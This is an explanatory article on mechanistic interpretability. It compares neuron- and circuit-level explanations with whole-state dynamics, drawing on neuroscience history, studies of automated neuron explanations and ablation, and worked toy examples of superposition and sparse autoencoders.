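# Can neural networks be explained by their neurons and circuits? The case for, the criticisms, and explanation by whole-state dynamics

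## Two ways to explain a network, and what an explanation must do

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, called neurons, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. A training procedure changes the weights little by little until the network does well on a large set of examples, so nobody designs the trained network in detail. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out how such a network produces its behaviour.

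Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight in a neural network, can measure every internal quantity exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the network as a whole. They lack a description at a useful level. One candidate describes the network's parts, including what single neurons respond to and how small groups of components combine into circuits. The other tracks how the network's whole pattern of activity moves through a space of possible patterns. Brain researchers were arguing over the same choice long before large artificial networks existed.

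### The pieces of a network

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinearity f, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. The output, f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + bias), is a single number called the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum.

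Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain neurons as one part of a larger design. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later layer adds its output. The layers come in pairs called blocks. The first layer in a block contains attention heads, which copy information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then adds the weighted mixture of their information to the stream. The second layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a layer of neurons and adds a weighted combination of their activations to the stream. After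 the last block, an unembedding step converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers have tested many of their methods, has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

A network's state at one step is the list of all its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each activation. Successive states form a trajectory through this space. In a recurrent network, which updates the same neurons repeatedly, the steps are moments in time. In a transformer, one can follow the residual stream from layer to layer or from one generated token to the next. Both styles of explanation start from the same numbers, because the state contains only the activations.

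### One small network, described twice

Consider a recurrent network of two neurons, A and B, with activations a and b. At every step the network applies two rules:

new a = max(0, a − b/2)

new b = max(0, b − a/2)

The network's task is to pick the larger of two starting numbers. If it starts at a = 6 and b = 4, one step gives 4 and 1, the next gives 3.5 and 0, and then nothing changes. A is still active and B is silent, which is correct because a started larger.

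In the description by parts, each neuron carries its own activation forward and inhibits the other with a strength of one half. The neuron that starts higher inhibits the other more than it is inhibited, so the gap between them widens until the weaker one reaches zero and stops inhibiting the stronger. The network is a small circuit, and we can say what each connection does.

In the description by state, the network's state is a point in the plane, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical. The state starts at (6, 4), moves to (4, 1), then to (3.5, 0), and stops. As long as both neurons stay active, each step multiplies the difference a − b by 1.5 and halves the sum a + b. Every start below the diagonal line a = b therefore ends on the horizontal axis, and every start above it ends on the vertical one. These resting places are called fixed points, and they play a large part in explanations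 of bigger recurrent networks. The outcome depends only on the sign of a − b, which corresponds to a direction in the plane and not to the activation of either neuron.

Both descriptions are correct, and one line of algebra converts one into the other. With two neurons, the choice between them is a matter of taste. Both are harder to give for GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 neurons in its MLP layers alone. A given neuron may have no function that anyone can identify, and the space has too many dimensions to draw.

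### From single cells to populations

Around 1900 the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued that the nervous system consists of separate cells. The "neuron doctrine" that grew out of this work treated the single cell as the unit of both structure and function. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow extended the doctrine to perception. He proposed that what an animal perceives corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level cells out of a very large number. In his account, each of these cells represents something about as complex as what a word describes, and vigorous firing means high confidence that the thing is present.

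The approach had successes. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits the search for each cell's receptive field, the feature of the sensory world that activates it, with the discovery that several brain regions have a columnar organisation. The same review describes problems with the approach in motor cortex. Cells there were tuned both to high-level properties of a movement, such as its speed, and to low-level ones, such as muscle force. The correlations between a cell's activity and the movement also changed over time, which makes the cell's function hard to specify.

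*The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021) describes the alternative, the belief that the population of neurons is the fundamental unit of computation, and traces it to Donald Hebb's cell assemblies in the 1940s and Apostolos Georgopoulos's population vectors in the 1980s. This view uses the terms already introduced for the two-neuron network, with firing rates in place of activations, and adds the manifold, the part of the state space that the observed states occupy. Because neurons' activities are correlated, the manifold usually has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

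One of their examples shows what the change of view can add. In inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, the direction of the state vector indicates which object the animal is seeing. Andrew Jaegle and colleagues found that the vector's length predicts how well the animal will later remember the object. The length pools activity from all the recorded cells, including those that prefer other objects, so a researcher studying one cell at a time would have had little reason to compute it.

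In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer named the two camps. The "Sherringtonian" view explains cognition by particular neurons and the connections between them. It is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing signals from cell to cell. The "Hopfieldian" view explains cognition by state spaces and the movements within them or transformations between them. It is named after John Hopfield, whose model networks store memories in the joint activity of many units. Hopfieldians agree that cells and wiring matter, but they use them to explain the state spaces rather than to explain cognition directly. In the same way, a window breaks because glass is brittle, and the molecular structure of the glass explains why it is brittle.

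Barack and Krakauer illustrate the difference with a task in which a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, some drifting together, and reports the direction of drift with an eye movement. On the Sherringtonian account, cells in a visual area called MT signal the motion, cells in the lateral intraparietal area add up the evidence, and the eyes move when the total reaches a threshold. But many lateral intraparietal cells don't show this accumulation individually, although it appears when researchers combine the cells' activity.

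That finding is a good reason to record from populations. It does less to settle which level explains the network, because a Sherringtonian can accept a population code as long as each cell has its place in the circuit. Hopfieldians can likewise account for grid cells, which are a difficult case for them. Each grid cell fires when an animal stands at any point of a regular lattice covering its surroundings. Hopfieldians say that the population as a whole keeps track of position, and that the neat tuning of single cells results from how it does so. If each side can explain the other's best examples, more examples of the same kind will not settle the disagreement.

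Barack and Krakauer's model example of a Hopfieldian explanation also has a gap. When monkeys made errors in a memory task, the activity of their prefrontal cortex varied along fewer dimensions than when they answered correctly, and Barack and Krakauer take this collapse to help explain the errors. Ebitz and Hayden are more cautious about the same result. The experimenters estimated dimensionality by counting how many ways a simple classifier could sort the activity, but a classifier also fails when the activity is noisier, so noise could also lower the estimate. The dispute is still open among neuroscientists. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues organised a conference debate on bringing the two views together (*Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, 2023), with Barack and Krakauer among the speakers.

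### The same turn in interpretability

Interpretability researchers also began with single units. Early studies of image-recognition networks found neurons that responded to recognisable objects and patterns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as a homage to the neuron doctrine. *Zoom In* (Olah, Goh and colleagues, 2020) turned the approach into a programme with three claims: networks contain meaningful features, weights connect these features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

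Two findings weakened the case for explaining networks by single neurons. Many neurons proved to be polysemantic, responding to several seemingly unrelated things. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues reported that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it. Neither finding ruled out such explanations, and in 2020 David Bau and colleagues found units with a clear meaning whose manipulation changed what the network did. But researchers could no longer assume that single neurons were the right unit of explanation. Many turned to features spread across neurons, prompted by the hypothesis of superposition (that a network represents more features than it has dimensions). Some turned to the geometry and movement of whole states.

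In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare this history with that of neuroscience and find the same sequence in both, from selective units to populations to dynamics. The parallel is real, but research on networks did not strictly follow that order. Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 1981 that a network's representations need not line up with single units, and David Sussillo and Omri Barak explained recurrent networks by movement through state space in 2013, seven years before *Zoom In*. The more useful part of the comparison is Hu and colleagues' advice that researchers treat the choice to explain with neurons, circuits or trajectories as a hypothesis and test it against the neighbouring levels. Someone who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population can perform the task without it, and someone who finds a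 pattern in the population should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce it.

### When explanation by parts works

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used the example of a building to work out a condition under which studying parts separately is a sound method. The building's outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and poorly insulated partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has its own temperature. Within a few hours, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

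If we write the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a square table, the large numbers sit in blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every entry outside the blocks is at most some small number ε. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way, through something like a room's average temperature. This justifies studying one part by itself and then summarising its interactions with the rest.

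The two-neuron network does not meet the condition if its parts are A and B. Each neuron's next value depends on its own current value with a weight of 1, and the other neuron inhibits it with a weight of ½, which is too large to ignore. If the inhibition were one hundredth instead, the start (6, 4) would lead to (5.96, 3.94), and B would take 81 steps to reach zero. Over a few steps, one could then ignore B and predict A with only a small error.

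The original network can also be divided another way. While both neurons are active, the sum a + b and the difference a − b do not interact. One halves and the other grows by half. In those coordinates, the system is perfectly decomposable until the ReLU sets a neuron to zero. So a network that does not divide cleanly into neurons may still divide cleanly into other units, and much of the later search for better units is a search for such coordinates.

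Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought such systems were common in nature, because complex things arise much faster when they can form out of stable sub-assemblies. This argument may not apply to trained networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and nothing in the usual objective favours keeping groups of neurons apart. Simon also noted an exception in the economy, where household consumption is strongly linked to most industries and so keeps them from separating into neat blocks. The residual stream plays a similar role in a transformer, since every attention head and MLP layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. Evidence collected by Sharkey and colleagues also suggests that networks are hard to decompose, since attention heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic, and some representations may extend over several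 layers.

Simon also suggested that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. Interpretability research risks a biased sample for a similar reason, since a search for separable parts will tend to find the parts that separate. Its successes will provide little evidence about how much of a network can't be separated this way.

### What an explanation must do

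A description of either kind can sound convincing but be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Six demands help separate good explanations from plausible ones. An explanation can meet some and fail others, as the two-neuron network shows.

- It predicts behaviour. Given an input, the explanation yields the network's output. The rule "the neuron with the larger starting number stays active" does this.
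- It survives intervention. When a researcher changes something inside the network, the effect is the one the explanation implies. Moving the state from (4, 1) to (1, 4) partway through should leave B active instead of A, and it does. Prediction alone is not enough here because, as Hu and colleagues stress, a network's activations can contain information that plays no part in producing the output.
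- It leaves little out. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reproduces what the full network does. The rule about the larger number gives the survivor but not its final activation, which is 3.5 from a start of (6, 4) and 5.5 from (6, 1). Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a stricter standard, on which the explanation's intermediate steps must match the network's as well as its outputs.
- It is unique. This is the question of identifiability: whether the accepted tests single out one explanation or let several incompatible ones pass. The circuit and the trajectory of the small network are no threat to uniqueness, since each follows from the other.
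- It holds on new inputs. "A stays active if it starts above 5" is right for the starts (6, 4) and (4, 6). It fails at (7, 8), where B stays active.
- A person can understand it. A table of every start and its outcome would predict perfectly and teach nobody anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, but only of the right sort, since a zip file is compact and leaves its reader no wiser. They also admit that the hope of meeting this demand rests on a conjecture, namely that people can understand the algorithms which networks learn when they generalise.

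An explanation is adequate only relative to a stated purpose, which determines how far it has to go on each count. Sharkey and colleagues likewise define understanding in practical terms, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. An engineer who wants to remove one bad habit from a language model needs an explanation that correctly predicts the effects of intervening on the network, for the inputs where the habit appears, but it can leave out a good deal. An auditor who has to judge whether the same model could behave dangerously in untested situations needs a more complete explanation, because the dangerous behaviour may depend on something the engineer's explanation leaves out.

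## Explaining a neuron by what makes it fire

The simplest explanation of a neuron is a description of the inputs that activate it. Neuroscientists have long looked for such descriptions, and the search is easier in an artificial network because a researcher can record every neuron at once, on as much text or as many images as computing power allows. The descriptions are easy to produce and often plausible. It is harder to show that they predict the neuron's response to new inputs, or that the neuron affects the network's output as they suggest.

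### From activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 307,200 MLP neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which writes a description of each neuron, and the simulator, which tests that description. The procedure has five steps.

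1. The researchers run a large body of text through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who built on OpenAI's code, put the amount at 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, drawn at random from the model's training data.
2. For each neuron, they pick out the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.
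3. The explainer receives these excerpts as a list of tokens with an activation beside each, and writes a short phrase such as "days of the week".
4. The simulator receives the phrase and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
5. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

The comparison is a correlation coefficient. If sᵢ is the simulated activation on token i, aᵢ is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages, then

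score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

A score of 1 means the simulated and real activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The score is 0.87, even though the simulator missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron fired.

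Correlation also ignores whether the simulator's mistakes matter to the network. Bills and colleagues defined a second score for this purpose, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in full. The researchers run the network with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones, and measure how far its next-token probabilities move. They repeat the measurement with the neuron fixed at its average activation. If the two average shifts are D(simulated) and D(mean), then

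ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that works no better in the network than a constant value scores 0. This test requires many extra runs of the network, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

In a post with the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were "not very interesting". The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models.

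A low score can mean that a neuron has no short description or that the explainer failed to find one. Lee and colleagues tested part of the second possibility by changing how they presented the excerpts to the explainer. When the explainer was GPT-3.5, showing it plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens raised the average score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. The format made little difference with GPT-4, a stronger model, which scored about 0.12 with all five formats they tried. They used GPT-3.5 as the simulator throughout, which may have lowered all the scores.

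Another experiment by Bills and colleagues casts doubt on the neuron as the unit of explanation. Instead of single neurons, they searched layer 10 for weighted combinations of activations that were easy to describe. These directions scored 0.718 on average. Some of the improvement over single neurons may not be real, because the search optimised the same score used to evaluate the results, but we would expect an improvement if superposition spreads features across many neurons.

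### Convincing examples from the wrong dataset

A description based on a neuron's strongest examples depends on where those examples come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows this with neuron 221 of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs, which suggested that it responded to song titles. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In novels, the top sentences described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

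Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a neuron most or were chosen at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the geometry of BERT's vector space, where similar sentences have similar vectors. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. If this explanation is right, directions chosen at random should look meaningful too, and they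 did in 82% of cases. A coherent set of top examples is therefore very weak evidence that a neuron is a special unit.

The BERT result may not fully apply to the neurons that Bills and colleagues described. Bolukbasi and colleagues' "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence. These coordinates can be negative, and they do not come directly from a nonlinearity. Bills and colleagues described MLP neurons, whose activations do come directly from a nonlinearity, so there is more reason to expect them to differ from random directions. The warning about datasets is harder to dismiss, because any collection of text covers only a small part of the range of possible sentences.

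The same study also found evidence that some directions keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences of each dataset into five bands by activation and counted common words in each band. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency changed steadily from band to band in all four datasets. By chance, a steady trend would appear in a single dataset 1.7% of the time and almost never in all four. A researcher who uses several datasets and the whole range of activations can find patterns that would not show in the top ten sentences.

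### High scores, frequent errors

Even a description that scores well on new text may be wrong about much of what the neuron does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits it and on nothing else. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted. Two numbers summarise the results:

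precision = the share of fitting phrases on which the neuron fires

recall = the share of phrases on which the neuron fires that fit the description

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as responding to colour words, fired on violet and pink but not on magenta, and also fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

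A description with these errors can still score high because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test excerpts. They used ten per neuron, five containing its top activations and five drawn at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on "2000", so half of the description is wrong. The top five excerpts will all contain "2000", and the simulator will get them right. Its mistake appears only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. When p is one in a thousand, that is about 0.5%, so the test misses the mistake 99.5% of the time.

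Huang and colleagues found that the neurons did not fire on more than a third of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, even though the test counted any activation above zero as firing. That rule is arguably unfair to the descriptions when measuring recall, because OpenAI claimed only that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Under the rule, a description that mentions only colours loses recall if the neuron also responds faintly to bakeries.

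Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons affect the model's answers. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", and replaced some neurons' activations with those from the same prompt about the year 2000. If these neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. The tests covered numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations. The researchers chose which neurons to swap at random, by GPT-4's descriptions, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts. Except for numbers, swapping neurons chosen by description worked about as well as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons chosen by their activations worked far better. In the first layer, swapping the fifth of neurons that tracked the words most closely had 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

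Activations therefore help locate the neurons that matter, but much of that information is lost when GPT-4 turns them into a phrase, partly because the wording is vague. More than 30% of the descriptions contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items", for example, includes lasagne. Leo Gao, who worked on the project with Bills, had already noticed during it that the descriptions were too broad. Better wording would not solve every problem, though, because Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

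Checking a neuron's description carefully is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) looked for the best way to use human raters on a budget of about $2.20 for each neuron-description pair. The best plan used three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, and the estimated correlation still had an expected error of 20 to 25%.

### Selective units and important units

It is possible to ask whether selective neurons matter without describing them in words at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did so in networks that sort images into classes. They averaged each unit's activation over the images of each class, and took the class with the highest average, μ(max), and the average over all the other classes, μ(rest). Their selectivity index is

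selectivity = (μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest))

A unit whose activation averages 6 on images of cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class, and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time by fixing their activations at zero, and measured how much the error on test images grew. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. (In the networks for photographs, a "unit" is a whole feature map, the output of one set of weights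 applied at every position in the image.) A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, also gave no evidence that selective units matter more.

In the same study, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner as units were removed than networks that had learned real patterns. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, made networks more robust to these removals and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might mislead researchers about how networks work.

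The conclusion depends on measuring damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, after training it to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Since each class contributes 1/365 of the total, the loss on youth hostels lowers the overall figure by just 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points.

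When Zhou and colleagues measured damage by the worst-hit class, selectivity became a useful predictor. In 38% of cases, a simple classifier given only a unit's selectivity for each class correctly predicted which of 365 classes would be damaged most by removing the unit. The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by luck, so as a control they mixed the units of a layer by a random rotation and removed the resulting directions one at a time. Removing a real unit in the image network did more damage to its worst-hit class than removing a random direction. By contrast, the coordinates of BERT's sentence vectors looked no more meaningful than random directions.

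The two studies agree about the facts but disagree about what "important" means. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity does little to predict its effect on overall accuracy, and Morcos and colleagues had not looked at single classes. An explanation of how a network recognises bedrooms should include the bed unit. The class-based selectivity index is also a narrow measure of meaning, because a unit that detects wheels may respond to cars, ambulances and tow trucks, and so score low for any one of them.

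David Bau and colleagues looked for this wider kind of meaning in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They compared the units of VGG-16, another network trained to recognise scenes, with labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. Among the 512 units of its last convolutional layer, they found units that matched 51 kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, although the network was trained without object labels. A few of the units were important to how well the network classified scenes.

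Removing single units is a limited test, whichever accuracy one measures. If two units do the same job, removing either may change nothing, and the rest of the network can sometimes compensate for the missing unit. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such duplicates, along with units that mattered for most classes, for a few, or not at all. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argue in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that removing a unit from a trained network shows whether that network relies on it, but not whether a network needs selective units to learn the task.

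They therefore added a term to the training objective that penalised class selectivity, so that networks had to learn the task with less of it, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. In a follow-up study, networks with reduced selectivity were more robust to realistic corruptions of their input images. But the kind of selectivity matters. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units tuned to edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less tuned ones.

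### Selective cells in the brain

Neuroscientists have tested selective cells in a similar way. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues studied recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory. According to Hu and colleagues, the task's variables could still be decoded from the population without the cells that were individually selective for them.

For example, suppose that each of 100 cells fires more in condition A than in condition B, by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. A guess about the condition based on one cell would be right 54% of the time, and few experimenters would call that cell selective. If the cells' noise is independent, adding up the activity of all 100 makes the difference ten times larger relative to the noise, and a guess based on the total is right 84% of the time.

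Rigotti and colleagues' result counts against the view that only selective cells carry the information, but it does not show that the rest of the brain uses the information in the unselective ones.

A 2026 study by Alish Dipani and N. Apurva Ratan Murty reports that selectivity for categories differs between the human brain and artificial networks. Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite this study in support of Morcos and colleagues' conclusion.

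Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, offer a more theoretical defence of the single neuron. They start from a point that favours the population view. One can often rotate a population's activity in state space, so that every neuron carries a new mixture of the old signals, without changing the computation. If nothing prevented such rotations, the tuning of any single neuron would be arbitrary. But brain cells cannot fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. Whittington and Dorrell argue that these two constraints alone can make one orientation of the activity better than all others.

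In their illustration, two neurons must represent two independent quantities, x and y, which each range evenly from 0 to 1. Energy is measured by the average of the squared firing rates, summed over both neurons. If one neuron fires at rate x and the other at rate y, the total is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons must instead carry (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. The second quantity can be negative but a firing rate can't, so 1/√2 must be added to it. Each neuron's average squared rate is then 7/12, and the total is 7/6. The rotated code carries the same information but uses 1.75 times the energy, so a network under pressure to save energy should give each neuron its own quantity.

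Whittington and Dorrell say that under such constraints, tuning can reveal which algorithm a network uses. They use an example from Devon Jarvis and colleagues, in which a small ReLU network must sort four points into two classes. No straight line separates the classes in two of the coordinates, but a third coordinate separates them by a gap Δ. When Δ is large, the network uses the gap and its hidden layer represents the points with two neurons, whereas when Δ is small, it gives each point its own neuron. The single neurons therefore show which solution the network has learned. Whittington and Dorrell find that the energy each solution requires can account for the switch.

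A comparable case in the brain is that of grid cells and place cells, the latter of which fire when an animal is in one particular spot. The two populations look very similar when researchers compress each one's activity into a few dimensions, but the tuning of individual cells shows that they are different types. Whittington and Dorrell concede that this comparison is slightly unfair, since other population analyses would also reveal the difference. They also say their thesis is far from proven, especially in vision, where researchers often don't know the algorithm or even the task.

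This defence does not contradict Morcos and colleagues, because a neuron can be a good clue to the algorithm even if the network can do without it. How well the defence applies to artificial networks depends on how closely they meet its conditions. ReLU activations cannot be negative, and training often penalises large weights, which acts somewhat like a limit on energy use. But the argument also requires the quantities to vary more or less independently, because a mixed code can use less energy when certain combinations never occur. The two-neuron example also has one neuron for each quantity, whereas a network that has to represent more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own.

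## Superposition, and learned features as replacement units

A language model may have to represent far more features than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents each feature as its own direction in activation space, and these directions overlap. Each neuron then helps to represent several features, which would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. Features could still serve as the units of an explanation if researchers can find their directions.

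### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three features, each of which is either absent (0) or present (1). It can use three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in the plane:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results) and applies a ReLU. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with either of the others.

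| Features present | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the readout is exact because the ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. When two are present, each reads as half its true value, and when all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

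The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 an axis each and always guess the same value for feature 3. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared errors are

three directions at 120 degrees: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

two axes and a constant guess: p(1 − p)

The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. Below that, packing in the third feature gives the smaller error, by a factor of 65 at p = 0.01. Packing causes errors only when at least two features appear together, which happens about 3p² of the time when features are rare, whereas ignoring a feature causes an error every time it appears. Without the ReLU, the packed arrangement would have 1.5 times the error of the two axes, however rare the features were.

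Neither neuron here represents a single feature. The first neuron's activation is x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the features' values, so it responds to all three.

### What the toy models showed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that training produces such arrangements without any instruction to do so. Their model squeezes a list of feature values x into a smaller number of dimensions and tries to restore it:

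h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The same model without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The changes between arrangements were abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compare them to phase changes in physics.

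A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. But storing features is easier than using them. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result that a single linear readout needs a width close to the square of the number of features active at once to recover every possible combination. For some families of tasks, computing the answers also takes more neurons than storing them.

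Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that it does, because they can arise without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features. Some researchers now argue that superposition was a misdiagnosis in language models too.

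### Learning the directions

In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features. In a real network, the researcher has only activations and must infer both the directions and how active each one is. Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

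fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of learned feature i and fᵢ is its activation, while eᵢ, cᵢ and b are further weights and biases that the autoencoder learns. The training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activity of the learned features. A larger λ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Many later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

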